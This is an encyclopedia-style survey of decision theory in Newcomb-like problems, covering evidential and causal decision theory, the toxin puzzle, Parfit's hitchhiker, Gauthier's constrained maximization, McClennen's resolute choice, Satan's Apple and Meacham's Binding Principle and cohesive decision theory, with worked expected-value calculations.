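# Functional and updateless decision theory, and the commitment-based account of Newcomb-like problems

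## Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories, 1969 to 1981

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose among acts, given what she believes and wants. In most textbook cases, her way of thinking does not affect anything outside her. For example, whether it rains does not depend on which coat she picks. A Newcomb-like problem is a decision whose payoff depends on a prediction, copy or simulation of the agent's own choice. In such a problem, she can do better by being committed in advance to an act that looks worse when the time comes.

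Philosophers have explained that advantage in two ways. On commitment-based accounts, the agent who does well is keeping a commitment, either one she made or one she would have made if she had considered the matter earlier. The most recent such account is Elias Schmied's "commitment theory" of 2026. Others hold that the winning act is rational and needs no commitment to make it so. The main theories of this second kind are updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory (FDT). The disagreement goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

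### Two boxes and a prediction

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In 1974, Martin Gardner gave Nozick the mathematical games column of *Scientific American* to restate it for a wider readership, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

An agent faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second, which is closed, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the second ("one-boxing"). Earlier, a Predictor with an excellent record forecast which she would do. It put the million in the second box if it forecast one-boxing, and left it empty if it forecast two-boxing or expected her to choose at random. The agent knows all this, and she wants only money.

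| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The million is already there or it isn't, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead in either column, so the agent should take both boxes. This is dominance reasoning, which favors an act that beats the other in every state of the world. But an accurate Predictor makes two of the four cells rare, so one-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. That looks like an excellent reason to one-box.

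Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a solution, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. The rest proposed cheating or denied that the situation was possible. Nozick, who thought that dominance applies here, remarked that the two-boxers made almost no attempt to explain what is wrong with the argument for taking one box.

### The evidential and the causal formula

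An act is an option open to the agent at the moment of choice. Its expected value is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on her chance of passing. The probabilities must therefore depend on the act, and the two standard theories differ over which kind of dependence matters.

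In evidential decision theory (EDT) the weight is the ordinary conditional probability of a state S given the act A. The value of the act is the sum over all the states, where u is the worth of each outcome:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

V measures how good the news would be if the agent learned that she was going to do A. In causal decision theory (CDT) the weight is the probability that S would hold if she were to do A:

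U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, S would hold) × u(A and S)

Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal formula in a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis. Gibbard and Harper developed it in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978) and gave the two quantities their letters. Lewis did without the "if" clauses in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). He assigned a probability to each way the things the agent cares about might depend causally on her act, then averaged over these possibilities. The two versions give the same answer to Newcomb's problem.

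Suppose the Predictor is right 95% of the time, whichever way people choose. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has the evidential sums:

V(one box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

V(both boxes) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

An evidentialist therefore takes one box. For the causalist, nothing the agent does now can alter what is in the second box, so the probability that it holds the million, call it q, is the same for both acts:

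U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

The causal value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever the value of q. If the agent expects to two-box, and so puts q at 5%, the causal values are $50,000 for one box and $51,000 for both. The evidential formula also gives $51,000 for two-boxing, but it gives $950,000 for one-boxing.

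The evidential verdict does not need a very good Predictor. Write p for its accuracy, again the same for both kinds of chooser. One-boxing has the higher V when

1,000,000p > 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p

which simplifies to 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. A forecaster barely better than a coin is enough. This cut-off assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last, as Nozick pointed out to the many readers who had worked it out for themselves. A more general condition, which does not require equal accuracy for both kinds of chooser, appears in Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, a four-page article also from 1981: one-boxing has the higher V whenever the million is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by over 0.001. If 30% of one-boxers and 20% of two-boxers found the million, the evidentialist would still take one box.

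The puzzle also arises without a forecaster. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners choose separately whether to confess, and whatever the other does, each gets a shorter sentence by confessing. In Schwarz's version, both get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves eight years. Suppose a prisoner is 80% confident that her partner, who thinks much as she does, will make the same choice. Her expected sentence is then 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 if she stays silent. An evidentialist would therefore stay silent, while a causalist would confess because her silence would not cause her partner to stay silent.

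### The smoking lesion

If rational choice depended only on news value, one-boxing would be the obvious choice. Many philosophers reject this standard because of what it implies in other cases. In the 1950s, tobacco companies responded to the link between smoking and cancer by suggesting that one genetic condition causes both the desire to smoke and the disease. The hypothetical case in which they were right is known as the smoking lesion, because some versions replace the gene with a lesion.

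Schwarz gives it numbers. Smoking is worth 1 to the agent and cancer costs her 10, so the four outcomes are worth 1 (smoking, no cancer), 0 (neither), −9 (both) and −10 (cancer without smoking). The probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. Then

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

and the evidentialist gives up smoking. Yet by hypothesis abstaining does nothing for her health. She has the gene or she lacks it, and in both cases she is better off by 1 if she smokes. All she gains by abstaining is the absence of a bad sign. Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news".

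Nozick used a similar case against EDT. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because that choice would suggest he had the healthy father. Nozick thought this reasoning "perfectly wild". He also warned that a clear case cannot by itself settle an unclear one, because whatever makes one clear and the other unclear may be a reason to treat them differently.

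Evidentialists reply with what philosophers call the tickle defence. If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, an agent who notices the desire in herself already has evidence that she carries the gene. Smoking then gives her no further evidence, so the two conditional probabilities are equal and she may as well smoke. This is a good reply for realistic versions of the story. It is weaker against a version in which the act remains evidence even after the agent has considered her desires, and philosophers can stipulate such a version. In that case the evidentialist has to accept the odd verdict or change her theory.

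### The transparent version

In the cases so far, EDT has at least recommended the choice that tends to leave people richer, but it no longer does once the second box is transparent too. Gibbard and Harper described a variant in which the subject takes the contents of the opaque box and learns what they are before deciding whether to take the thousand as well. In Greene's version, from *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), before people accept or refuse the thousand, a psychologist tells them whether he has put the million in their bank account.

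Neither description specifies exactly what the Predictor forecasts. This matters here because the agent may act one way on seeing a full box and another on seeing an empty one. She has a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. Suppose the Predictor tried to forecast her eventual act. If her policy were to one-box on seeing a full box and two-box on seeing an empty one, either forecast would come true. With the reverse policy, neither would. The case is well defined if the Predictor forecasts only what she would do on seeing the million. It fills the second box if it forecasts that she would then leave the thousand, and otherwise leaves the box empty. With a Predictor that never errs, the four possible policies pay as follows.

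| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | What she finds | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | Nothing | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Nothing | $1,000 |

Causalists follow the policy in the last row for the same reason as before, and evidentialists now follow it too. Once the agent has seen the million, its probability is 1 whichever act she conditions on, so two-boxing has a V of 1,001,000 and one-boxing has a V of 1,000,000. If she has seen an empty box, the values are 1,000 and 0. She takes both boxes in either case, the Predictor foresees this, and she usually gets $1,000.

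An evidentialist would therefore pay not to learn what is in the boxes. Schwarz sets it as an exercise to show that, in the ordinary closed-box problem, an evidentialist would give the Predictor £500 not to reveal the contents. On the 95% figures, she would pay much more. If she looks, she will two-box and expects £51,000, and if she doesn't look, she will one-box and expects £950,000. Causalists count this against EDT, on the grounds that a rational agent should not pay to avoid free information.

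### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis, a two-boxer, answered that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because the Predictor had already reserved it for the irrational before they chose. Following Gibbard and Harper, he argued that if someone good at predicting behaviour rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich, but that is no argument for irrationality. Schwarz compares the problem to a choice between two buttons, "dark" and "blonde", where people who press the one that matches their hair get a thousand if they are dark and a million if they are blonde. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" becomes a millionaire, but a dark-haired person who presses "dark" has not made a mistake.

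A one-boxer will say that hair colour has nothing to do with how people choose, whereas the Predictor pays them for how they choose. The reply also assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point at issue. Lewis saw this and asked whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can always make the irrational rich. He concluded, with regret, that they could not.

In his proof, Lewis imagines that the Predictor now announces it will leave a million exactly when it foresees the choice with the lower V. If one-boxing has the lower V, the million is almost certainly there for one-boxers and not for two-boxers, so one-boxing has the higher V after all. If two-boxing has the lower V, the same reasoning gives it the higher V. If the two are tied, neither choice is irrational, so the Predictor leaves nothing and two-boxing has the higher V by a thousand. Every case leads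 to a contradiction, so the game is impossible. An evidentialist can never expect, at the time of choice, that the act she thinks irrational will bring the million. Lewis called the result a standoff.

The transparent version does not refute the proof, but it leaves evidentialists little comfort in it. Lewis's result holds because an agent who sees a full box does not expect to gain anything by one-boxing. But the agents who find full boxes are those who would leave the thousand, and evidentialists are not among them. As Greene observes, followers of some third theory could put the taunt to both causalists and evidentialists. An evidentialist who still two-boxes can say little in reply beyond what Gibbard and Harper said.

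Greene argues that the two sides are running different experiments. One side varies the act while holding the prediction fixed, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more every time. The other varies the decision theory the agent follows and lets the Predictor respond to it. Theories that endorse one-boxing then earn about $1,000,000, compared with about $1,000 for those that endorse two-boxing. Both results are correct, but they leave open whether rationality is a matter of the best act or of the best way of deciding.

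### Before the prediction

Both experiments support the same choice for an agent who encounters the problem early enough. Some of the readers who wrote to Gardner had noticed this, and said that if they began thinking about the problem before the Predictor made its forecast, they would do their best to settle on one box. A few hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick commented that they gave the Predictor too little credit.

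Before the forecast, what the agent is like can still causally influence what goes into the box. Suppose a causalist can precommit, that is, fix her later act in advance by an outside device or by resolve. She expects $950,000 if she commits to one-boxing and $51,000 if she does not, so she would pay up to $899,000 for the commitment. An evidentialist does not need the commitment when the second box is closed, because she will one-box anyway. When the box is transparent, she would take both boxes without a commitment, so she faces the same two sums as the causalist and would pay up to the same amount.

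Causalists can grant all this without giving up two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the view that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though the resulting one-boxing is irrational. Someone who neglected to prepare and now takes both boxes is choosing rationally in her circumstances, whatever mistake led to them. If a machine locks the first box, the agent cannot take the $1,000. But if she has only her own resolve to rely on, she must leave the money when, by her own theory, she has every reason to take it.

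## Commitments an agent actually makes, 1983 to 1994

Resolve alone seems unlikely to hold an agent to an act that she will have every reason not to perform. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) argued that she may be unable even to form the intention. Over the following decade, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen replied that she can form it and would be rational to carry it out. Derek Parfit agreed that she should commit herself if she can, but thought that keeping the commitment could still be irrational.

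### The toxin puzzle

A billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 to intend to drink a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If at midnight tonight she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon, he will put the money in her bank account tomorrow morning. A brain scanner, which she trusts completely, will detect whether she has the intention. Once the money has arrived, she may change her mind and keep it without drinking the toxin.

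By the afternoon, the million will either be in her account or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She can see tonight that she will have no reason to drink. She also cannot intend to drink now and plan to change her mind later, because someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink. The contract forbids her to hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, make herself forget the relevant facts, or arrange a penalty for failing to drink, such as forfeiting everything she owns.

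Kavka concluded that a person cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit her. He took intentions to be dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, and those reasons must come from the act itself or its consequences. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. In his view, reasons for acting limit what a person can intend, just as evidence limits what she can believe, however much she would gain from a different intention or belief.

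If Kavka is right, a causalist who hears about Newcomb's problem before the forecast may gain nothing by resolving to take one box. She would like to have the intention, but she expects to have no reason to leave the thousand behind when she chooses.

The toxin puzzle is not quite a Newcomb-like problem, though, because the billionaire pays the agent for intending to drink the toxin and doesn't predict whether she will. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) describes a "newcombized" version in which the billionaire pays if he predicts at midnight that she will drink. People who would drink clearly do better in that version. Greene argues that a causalist does as well as anyone in the original, since she would choose to have the intention before midnight and drop it afterwards. This assumes she can have the intention by choosing it, which Kavka denied. If Kavka was right, people who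 think it rational to drink have an advantage in the original too, because they can intend to drink.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) depends on what someone will do. A traveller's car has broken down at midnight in the desert. He has no money with him, but he promises the only other driver nearby a reward once she has driven him home. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away.

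Parfit made the case depend on whether the driver can detect a lie. Greene points out that the driver needs to know what the traveller will do. The traveller's transparent face matters only because it helps her predict this. His honest belief that he will pay is no use to her if she expects him to change his mind later.

Greene also supplies numbers. Getting home is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller and the reward is $1,000. A traveller who would pay has a 90% chance of rescue, and one who would not has a 10% chance. He cares only about getting home and keeping his money. He cannot bind himself (fix his later act irrevocably), and the driver cannot punish him if he refuses to pay. If being left in the desert counts as zero, his prospects are

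would pay: 0.9 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) + 0.1 × 0 = 899,100

would not pay: 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100,000

It is therefore worth $799,100 to him to be someone who would pay. But suppose that he is now at home with the driver waiting at the door:

pay: 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 999,000

keep the money: 1,000,000

A causalist keeps the money because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An evidentialist also keeps it because he already knows he is home, just as he would take both boxes after seeing the million. The driver can foresee this, so she leaves nine out of ten such travellers behind.

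She does not need to be nearly this good a judge of people. If she is right with probability p about both kinds of traveller, those who would pay do better on average when

999,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p)

or p > 0.50025, approximately. The case has the same structure as the transparent version of Newcomb's problem in which the Predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing the million. The traveller chooses whether to pay only if the driver has already taken him home. Greene thinks problems of this kind are common, since people who decide on tenure, parole, marriage or a security clearance all seem to rely on forecasts of how someone will behave afterwards.

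### Gauthier's constrained maximization

A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act with the highest expected value at the moment of choice. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier proposed applying the test of expected value to dispositions instead of acts. In the passage Greene quotes, a disposition for making choices is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. An act is then rational if it comes from a rational disposition. Gauthier called this constrained maximization. In terms of plans, if adopting a plan was best, the agent should carry it out when the time comes. The traveller's best plan includes paying, so it is rational for him to pay.

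In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argued for this with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both will do better if they harvest together. The neighbour will help him if she expects help in return. But once his crops are in, helping her would be work with no benefit to him. He is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, so his reputation doesn't matter, and he has no particular feeling for her. He is also a poor liar, so she will believe his assurance only if it is sincere. He can't sincerely assure her that he will do something he expects to have sufficient reason not to do. So if he always chooses each act by its consequences, he can't get her help and harvests alone.

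Gauthier argues that the farmer should compare whole courses of action. He can harvest alone, or he can give the assurance and then keep it, which is better. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would be better still. People sometimes do this, but nobody can choose it as a whole course, because an assurance given with a plan to break it is not sincere. Keeping his word is therefore part of the best course open to the farmer, and Gauthier counts this as the farmer's strongest reason to keep it when his neighbour's crops are ready.

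Gauthier considered the objection that harvesting alone may be the best a rational person can do, even though a talented liar or a man with a long-term stake in the farm could do better. He replied that rationality, unlike a lack of talent, does not limit what a person can do. A rational person chooses among the acts possible for her, and returning the help is one of them. Another objection is that the strength of a reason can change with time, so that the whole course of action weighs most when a person gives the assurance and the saved labour weighs most a fortnight later. Gauthier answered that a person aware of this change will foresee that he won't help, and so will be unable to give the assurance. This shows that a sincere person must expect to comply, but it leaves open whether he will have good reason to do so.

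### Threats and the revised test

The same reasoning is less attractive when it justifies carrying out a threat. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) describes Gauthier's earlier view that if it is best to intend an act, it is rational to intend it, and that if the intention is rational, so is the act. On this view, a country might deter a nuclear attack by intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be rational even though it was pointless and suicidal.

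Parfit attacked this view with an example he retells in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). Two men who cannot deceive each other are on a desert island. The first has a bomb and, hoping to enslave the second, has made himself someone who always carries out his threats. The second protects his freedom by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The second had good reason to become someone who ignores threats, so on Gauthier's early view he is rational to withhold the coconut and die.

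Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion but later revised his view. On his new test, as MacIntosh (2022) sets it out, an agent is irrational to carry out an intention if she expects to end up worse off by doing so than if she had never formed it. She also should not form an intention if she expects that carrying it out would have that result. The traveller may still pay, because he ends up $1,000 poorer but safely home. An agent may still drink the toxin, because she gets a million dollars and is ill for only one day. But the threat-ignorer may hand over the coconut, because he would be better off if he had never become a threat-ignorer.

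Parfit then changed the story. In the new version, the disposition saved the man's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Acquiring the disposition has still made his life go better on the whole, so by the revised standard he should refuse and die. Gauthier could avoid this conclusion by requiring that the disposition be good for the agent when he acts on it. But the traveller's disposition to pay would fail this requirement, because it does him no good once he is home.

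| An act is rational if it comes from a disposition that | Paying the driver | Refusing the coconut | Refusing it after the disposition once saved his life |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent had good reason to acquire | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| has made his life go better since he acquired it | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| makes his life go better now | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Under each of these versions, if the payment is rational, so is at least one fatal refusal. Anyone who wants to keep Gauthier's verdict on the traveller has to accept that it can be rational to die over a coconut, or find another test.

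The revised test also causes problems for ordinary promises when the benefit is uncertain. Suppose the neighbour's help gives Gauthier a good chance of getting his crops in before a storm, but the storm comes early and ruins them. If he now returns her help, he will be worse off than if he had never given the assurance, so the test forbids him to help. In a later article in *Ethics*, Finkelstein argued that the difficulty Gauthier saw in deterrent threats extends to assurances that involve risk. She considered whether a chance of a benefit might itself count as a benefit, in which case Gauthier would have received something for his promise even though he lost his crops.

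### Rational irrationality

Parfit thought that no such repair was necessary, because it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In an example he credits to Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber has watched him take it, sees that threats are now useless, and will soon leave, so taking the drug was rational. But while it lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. These acts achieve nothing, since the robber already knows what the drug does. Parfit found it hard to believe Gauthier's early view, on which the acts are rational because they come from an advantageous disposition.

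On Parfit's account, the self-interested traveller should, if he can, make himself into someone who will pay, even though paying will then be irrational. Gauthier agrees that this is the best kind of person to be, but thinks that such a person acts rationally when he hands over the money.

Gauthier argued that the disagreement matters in practice. Someone who thinks an act would be irrational may be unable to form the intention to do it, at least without drugs or hypnosis, so believing that the act is rational may benefit that person. Parfit accepted that this could be so, but said that a belief's usefulness is no evidence that it is true. He also reported Shelly Kagan's objection to an early form of the argument. In that version, Gauthier started from the standard theory that a rational act is the one expected to be best for the agent, and claimed that people should, by that theory, come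 to believe his own. Kagan replied that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's incompatible theory is false, and if the standard theory is false, its implications about what to believe do not matter.

### Resolute choice

McClennen defended the later act in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where he distinguished several ways of planning. A myopic planner considers only her present preferences, so she accepts the billionaire's offer and assumes that she will manage to form the intention. A sophisticated planner sees that she will not want to drink tomorrow and gives up on the money. A resolute chooser works out which plan is best, resolves to follow it, and later does so. Greene compares the resolution to an anchor dropped at the time of planning. When the choice arrives, the chooser goes by what was best when she made the plan. The resolute traveller therefore pays, and McClennen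 regards the payment as rational.

The main objection to both McClennen and Gauthier is that the agent already has the benefit when the time comes to act. The driver cannot take the rescue back, so the traveller seems to have no reason left to pay. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, puts the objection in terms of courses and acts. Intending to drink and then drinking is a better course than doing neither, but it does not follow that drinking is better than not drinking. When the afternoon comes, the agent can avoid a day of pain by not drinking.

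The resolute chooser answers that she should carry out her intention because it was rational to form it and everything has since turned out as she expected. Levy calls this a backward-looking reason, like the reason a person has to keep a promise. If she were someone who reopened the question at this point, she would have known that beforehand and could not have formed the intention that won her the money.

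McClennen thought of this as a problem of coordination within one person. In Greene's everyday example, a man who usually runs four laps of the park can't face it today, so he makes a deal with himself to run only three. But he knows that after three laps he will probably think it best to run the fourth, so the deal doesn't motivate him and he stays at home. A resolute runner, who could rely on himself to stop at three, would get most of his exercise. McClennen wanted a theory on which rationality is "a positive capacity, not a liability", and in this example the resolute runner's way of reasoning fits that description better.

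Levy disagrees with Gauthier, who judges a course of action by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course. By the same standard, Levy argues, Gauthier should judge the act of drinking by comparing it with not drinking. To avoid this, Gauthier needs to show that if a course is rational, each of its parts is too, and Levy finds no argument for that. People who stick to good plans may do better overall, but some of those plans could still contain irrational steps. This is a serious gap in Gauthier's case, although a resolute chooser would deny that courses and acts should be judged in the same way, because she does not think the act can be assessed separately once she has settled on the plan.

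### The agent who was not forewarned

Even if a resolution gives the agent a reason, she must already have made one. In the usual philosophical version of Newcomb's problem, she first hears of the Predictor when the boxes are in front of her, so she has had no chance to make a resolution. Greene points out that resolute choice then gives the same answer as straightforward maximization, and she takes both boxes.

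In a 2008 article, Chrisoula Andreou gave the name "Newxin" puzzles to transparent Newcomb problems in which the agent has no warning of the prediction. With a Predictor who is right 95% of the time, a resolute chooser can expect $950,000 if she hears about the game before the prediction, but only $51,000 if she hears about it afterwards.

The same thing can happen in the desert. Suppose the traveller is unconscious when the driver finds him, and she knows him well enough to judge whether he would pay. He wakes up at home and only then learns about the reward. He made no promise and no plan, so McClennen's theory gives him no reason to pay. The driver could foresee this too, and would probably have left him in the desert. Gauthier's rule is less definite because it does not specify when the plan has to be best. Paying was part of the best plan before the driver decided, but not afterwards.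 If the rule covers only plans the traveller actually adopted, it gives him no reason to pay either.

A general resolution, made years ago, to pay in all such cases would cover him, but only if he had thought to make it in time. A defender of actual commitments could also accept the result and say that people owe nothing if they have made no promise. But Gauthier and McClennen argued for their theories by saying that people who follow them do better, and here those people do as badly as everyone else. In a footnote, McClennen left open the possibility that what matters is what the agent would have resolved if she had considered the question earlier, but he did not develop the idea.

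## Commitments an agent would have made, 2004 to 2013

An agent who first hears of the Predictor when the boxes are in front of her has no prior commitment to keep, but she can still ask what she would have committed to if she had thought about the problem earlier. Decision theories built on that question grew out of a dispute about agents who cannot bind themselves. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003, published in *Mind* in 2004), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued that such agents can be perfectly rational and still fare badly. Meacham, in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), thought that this excused too much. He described a rule that requires an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do, whether or not she ever had the chance.

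### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple in half, then halves what remains, and so on without end. In a minute he will offer Eve the first piece, thirty seconds later the second, fifteen seconds after that the third, and so on, so he will have offered her every piece within two minutes. In Meacham's version each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. She loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which is worth 10 to her, if and only if she takes infinitely many pieces.

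Eve considers the first piece, which is worth 1/2 to her. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave the Garden anyway. If she takes only finitely many, one more will do no harm. Either way, she gains 1/2 by taking it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and almost 1 if she had stopped after a hundred.

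The argument assumes that taking one piece doesn't influence whether Eve takes the others. If she thought that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them, she should refuse it. But when she is sure there is no such influence, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take every piece. Planning to stop after a million doesn't help, because she will still gain then by taking the next one.

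To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece on her behalf. Advisor 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he should accept his piece, and so should everyone else. An evidentialist might disagree, because if the advisors think alike, one advisor's refusal would be a sign that the others are refusing too. Arntzenius and colleagues are causalists and do not count that as a reason to refuse.

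Eve can avoid the disaster if she chooses all her pieces at once. No set is best, since she could improve any finite set by adding a piece, but she can pick some large finite number. She could do the same when the pieces come one by one if she could bind herself, but the binding would have to be perfect. If she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, independently of the others, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

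Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that situations like this punish rational people "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They also reject the suggestion that Eve's choices are each rational but irrational as a sequence. They argue that people face decisions one at a time, and that a norm that applied only to the sequence would give her no motive at any particular moment. Bartha, Barker and Hájek are less comfortable with such cases in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*. They compare Eve's position to having circular preferences, a standard example of irrationality, and show that someone could exploit her through a series of trades even though nothing seems wrong with what she wants.

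### The Binding Principle

Meacham saw that the defence would also apply to Newcomb-like problems, although Eve's case is not one, since no one predicts her choices. He stated it generally as the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory.

An ability to bind oneself could consist of extra options or extra willpower. An agent with extra options can, at any point, choose a complete course of action and go straight to its outcome. An agent with extra willpower faces the same choices as everyone else but always does what she planned. Meacham argues that the defence needs the extra options, because willpower would not help Eve while she remained a causalist. If she plans to take every piece, she will follow the plan and end in the same disaster. If she plans to stop and does so,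 she refuses a piece that causal decision theory tells her to take, so she is no longer a causalist but something else, such as one of McClennen's resolute choosers.

The Binding Principle favours EDT in the argument over who ends up rich. Two-boxers had pointed out that evidentialists also end up poor in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. But an evidentialist who can bind herself will commit to one-boxing before she sees what is in the boxes, and will usually get the million. Only evidentialists who cannot bind themselves do badly, and under the Binding Principle their losses do not count against EDT.

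It also excuses a result that Arntzenius published in 2008. The Yankees and the Red Sox are to play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. Before each game the agent must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. The expected values are

Yankees: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.70

Red Sox: 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.70

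Just before she bets, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win or lose. A causalist ignores the prediction because it doesn't affect how the teams play, and she bets on the Yankees every time. An evidentialist always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet wins $2 if she hears she will win and loses only $1 if she hears she will lose. Over the ten games, the causalist expects to gain $7 and the evidentialist to lose $7. But if the evidentialist can bind herself before the predictor speaks, she will commit to the Yankees and do as well as the causalist.

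Binding does not always help the causalist in the same way. If the Predictor made its forecast before she was born, she cannot influence it even by binding herself, so she takes both boxes and usually finds only the thousand. An evidentialist will still bind herself to one-boxing, provided she does so before she looks, because the commitment is evidence that the Predictor forecast one-boxing. Under the Binding Principle, the evidentialist can therefore still ask the causalist why she isn't rich, but the causalist no longer has examples that let her ask the evidentialist the same question.

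An evidentialist has a reason to commit to one-boxing only if she was at some earlier time uncertain what the boxes contained. Meacham considers an agent whose first beliefs include what is in the boxes. She takes both boxes even if she can bind herself to take one. He denies that this counts against her theory in the same way, since she never expected one-boxing to make her rich and so never had a reason to commit to it. By this standard, a theory fails when its followers can foresee that they would do better by acting differently but still don't do so. This standard is narrower than comparing what different people end up with.

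With binding, both theories also pass a test that Brian Skyrms had proposed in 1982, which is whether a decision rule would recommend itself to someone choosing a rule to live by. Without it, EDT fails the test in the transparent version and CDT fails it in Satan's Apple. (Later writers call the procedure that a causalist would choose to turn herself into "Son-of-CDT".)

### A different problem

Meacham nevertheless rejects the Binding Principle by comparing it with an older defence of CDT. In an example of Gibbard and Harper's, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has arranged to be in the city where she expects him. As soon as he settles on one city, the other looks safer. Some causalists replied that this difficulty disappears if he can use a random device whose result Death cannot foresee. But a man with such a device has a 50% chance of surviving and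 a man without one has almost none, so they face different problems. If a theory gives bad advice to the man without the device, the good advice it would give to the man with one does not make up for that.

Saying that Eve would be all right if she could bind herself only describes how she would fare in a different situation. Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that if no decision theory could save an agent who is unable to bind herself, then no theory is at fault for failing to. But some theories would save Eve. A rule of stopping after a hundred pieces would keep her in the Garden, and she could follow it without any special powers.

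Greene makes a similar point about the traveller in the desert. If he could charm people into doing whatever he wanted, the driver would take him home regardless of what she predicted. But she leaves other travellers behind because she expects them not to pay, not because they lack charm. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, is more sympathetic to the idea that ideally rational agents could bind themselves, and in earlier work he defended the parallel idea about random devices. Even if he is right about ideal agents, people who cannot bind themselves still need advice.

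### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham needed an example of a rule that would help such people, and he constructed one. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a problem consists of her credences (her degrees of belief) at the time, her values and the acts open to her. It is a policy for a whole life. The "cohesive expected utility" of a strategy CS is

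CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

The sum is over all possible worlds w, where iu(w) is the value of w according to the agent's initial utilities and ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows the strategy. The supposition, marked by the colon, can be read evidentially or causally. Under cohesive decision theory, the agent should find the strategy with the highest CoEU and perform the act it assigns to her present problem.

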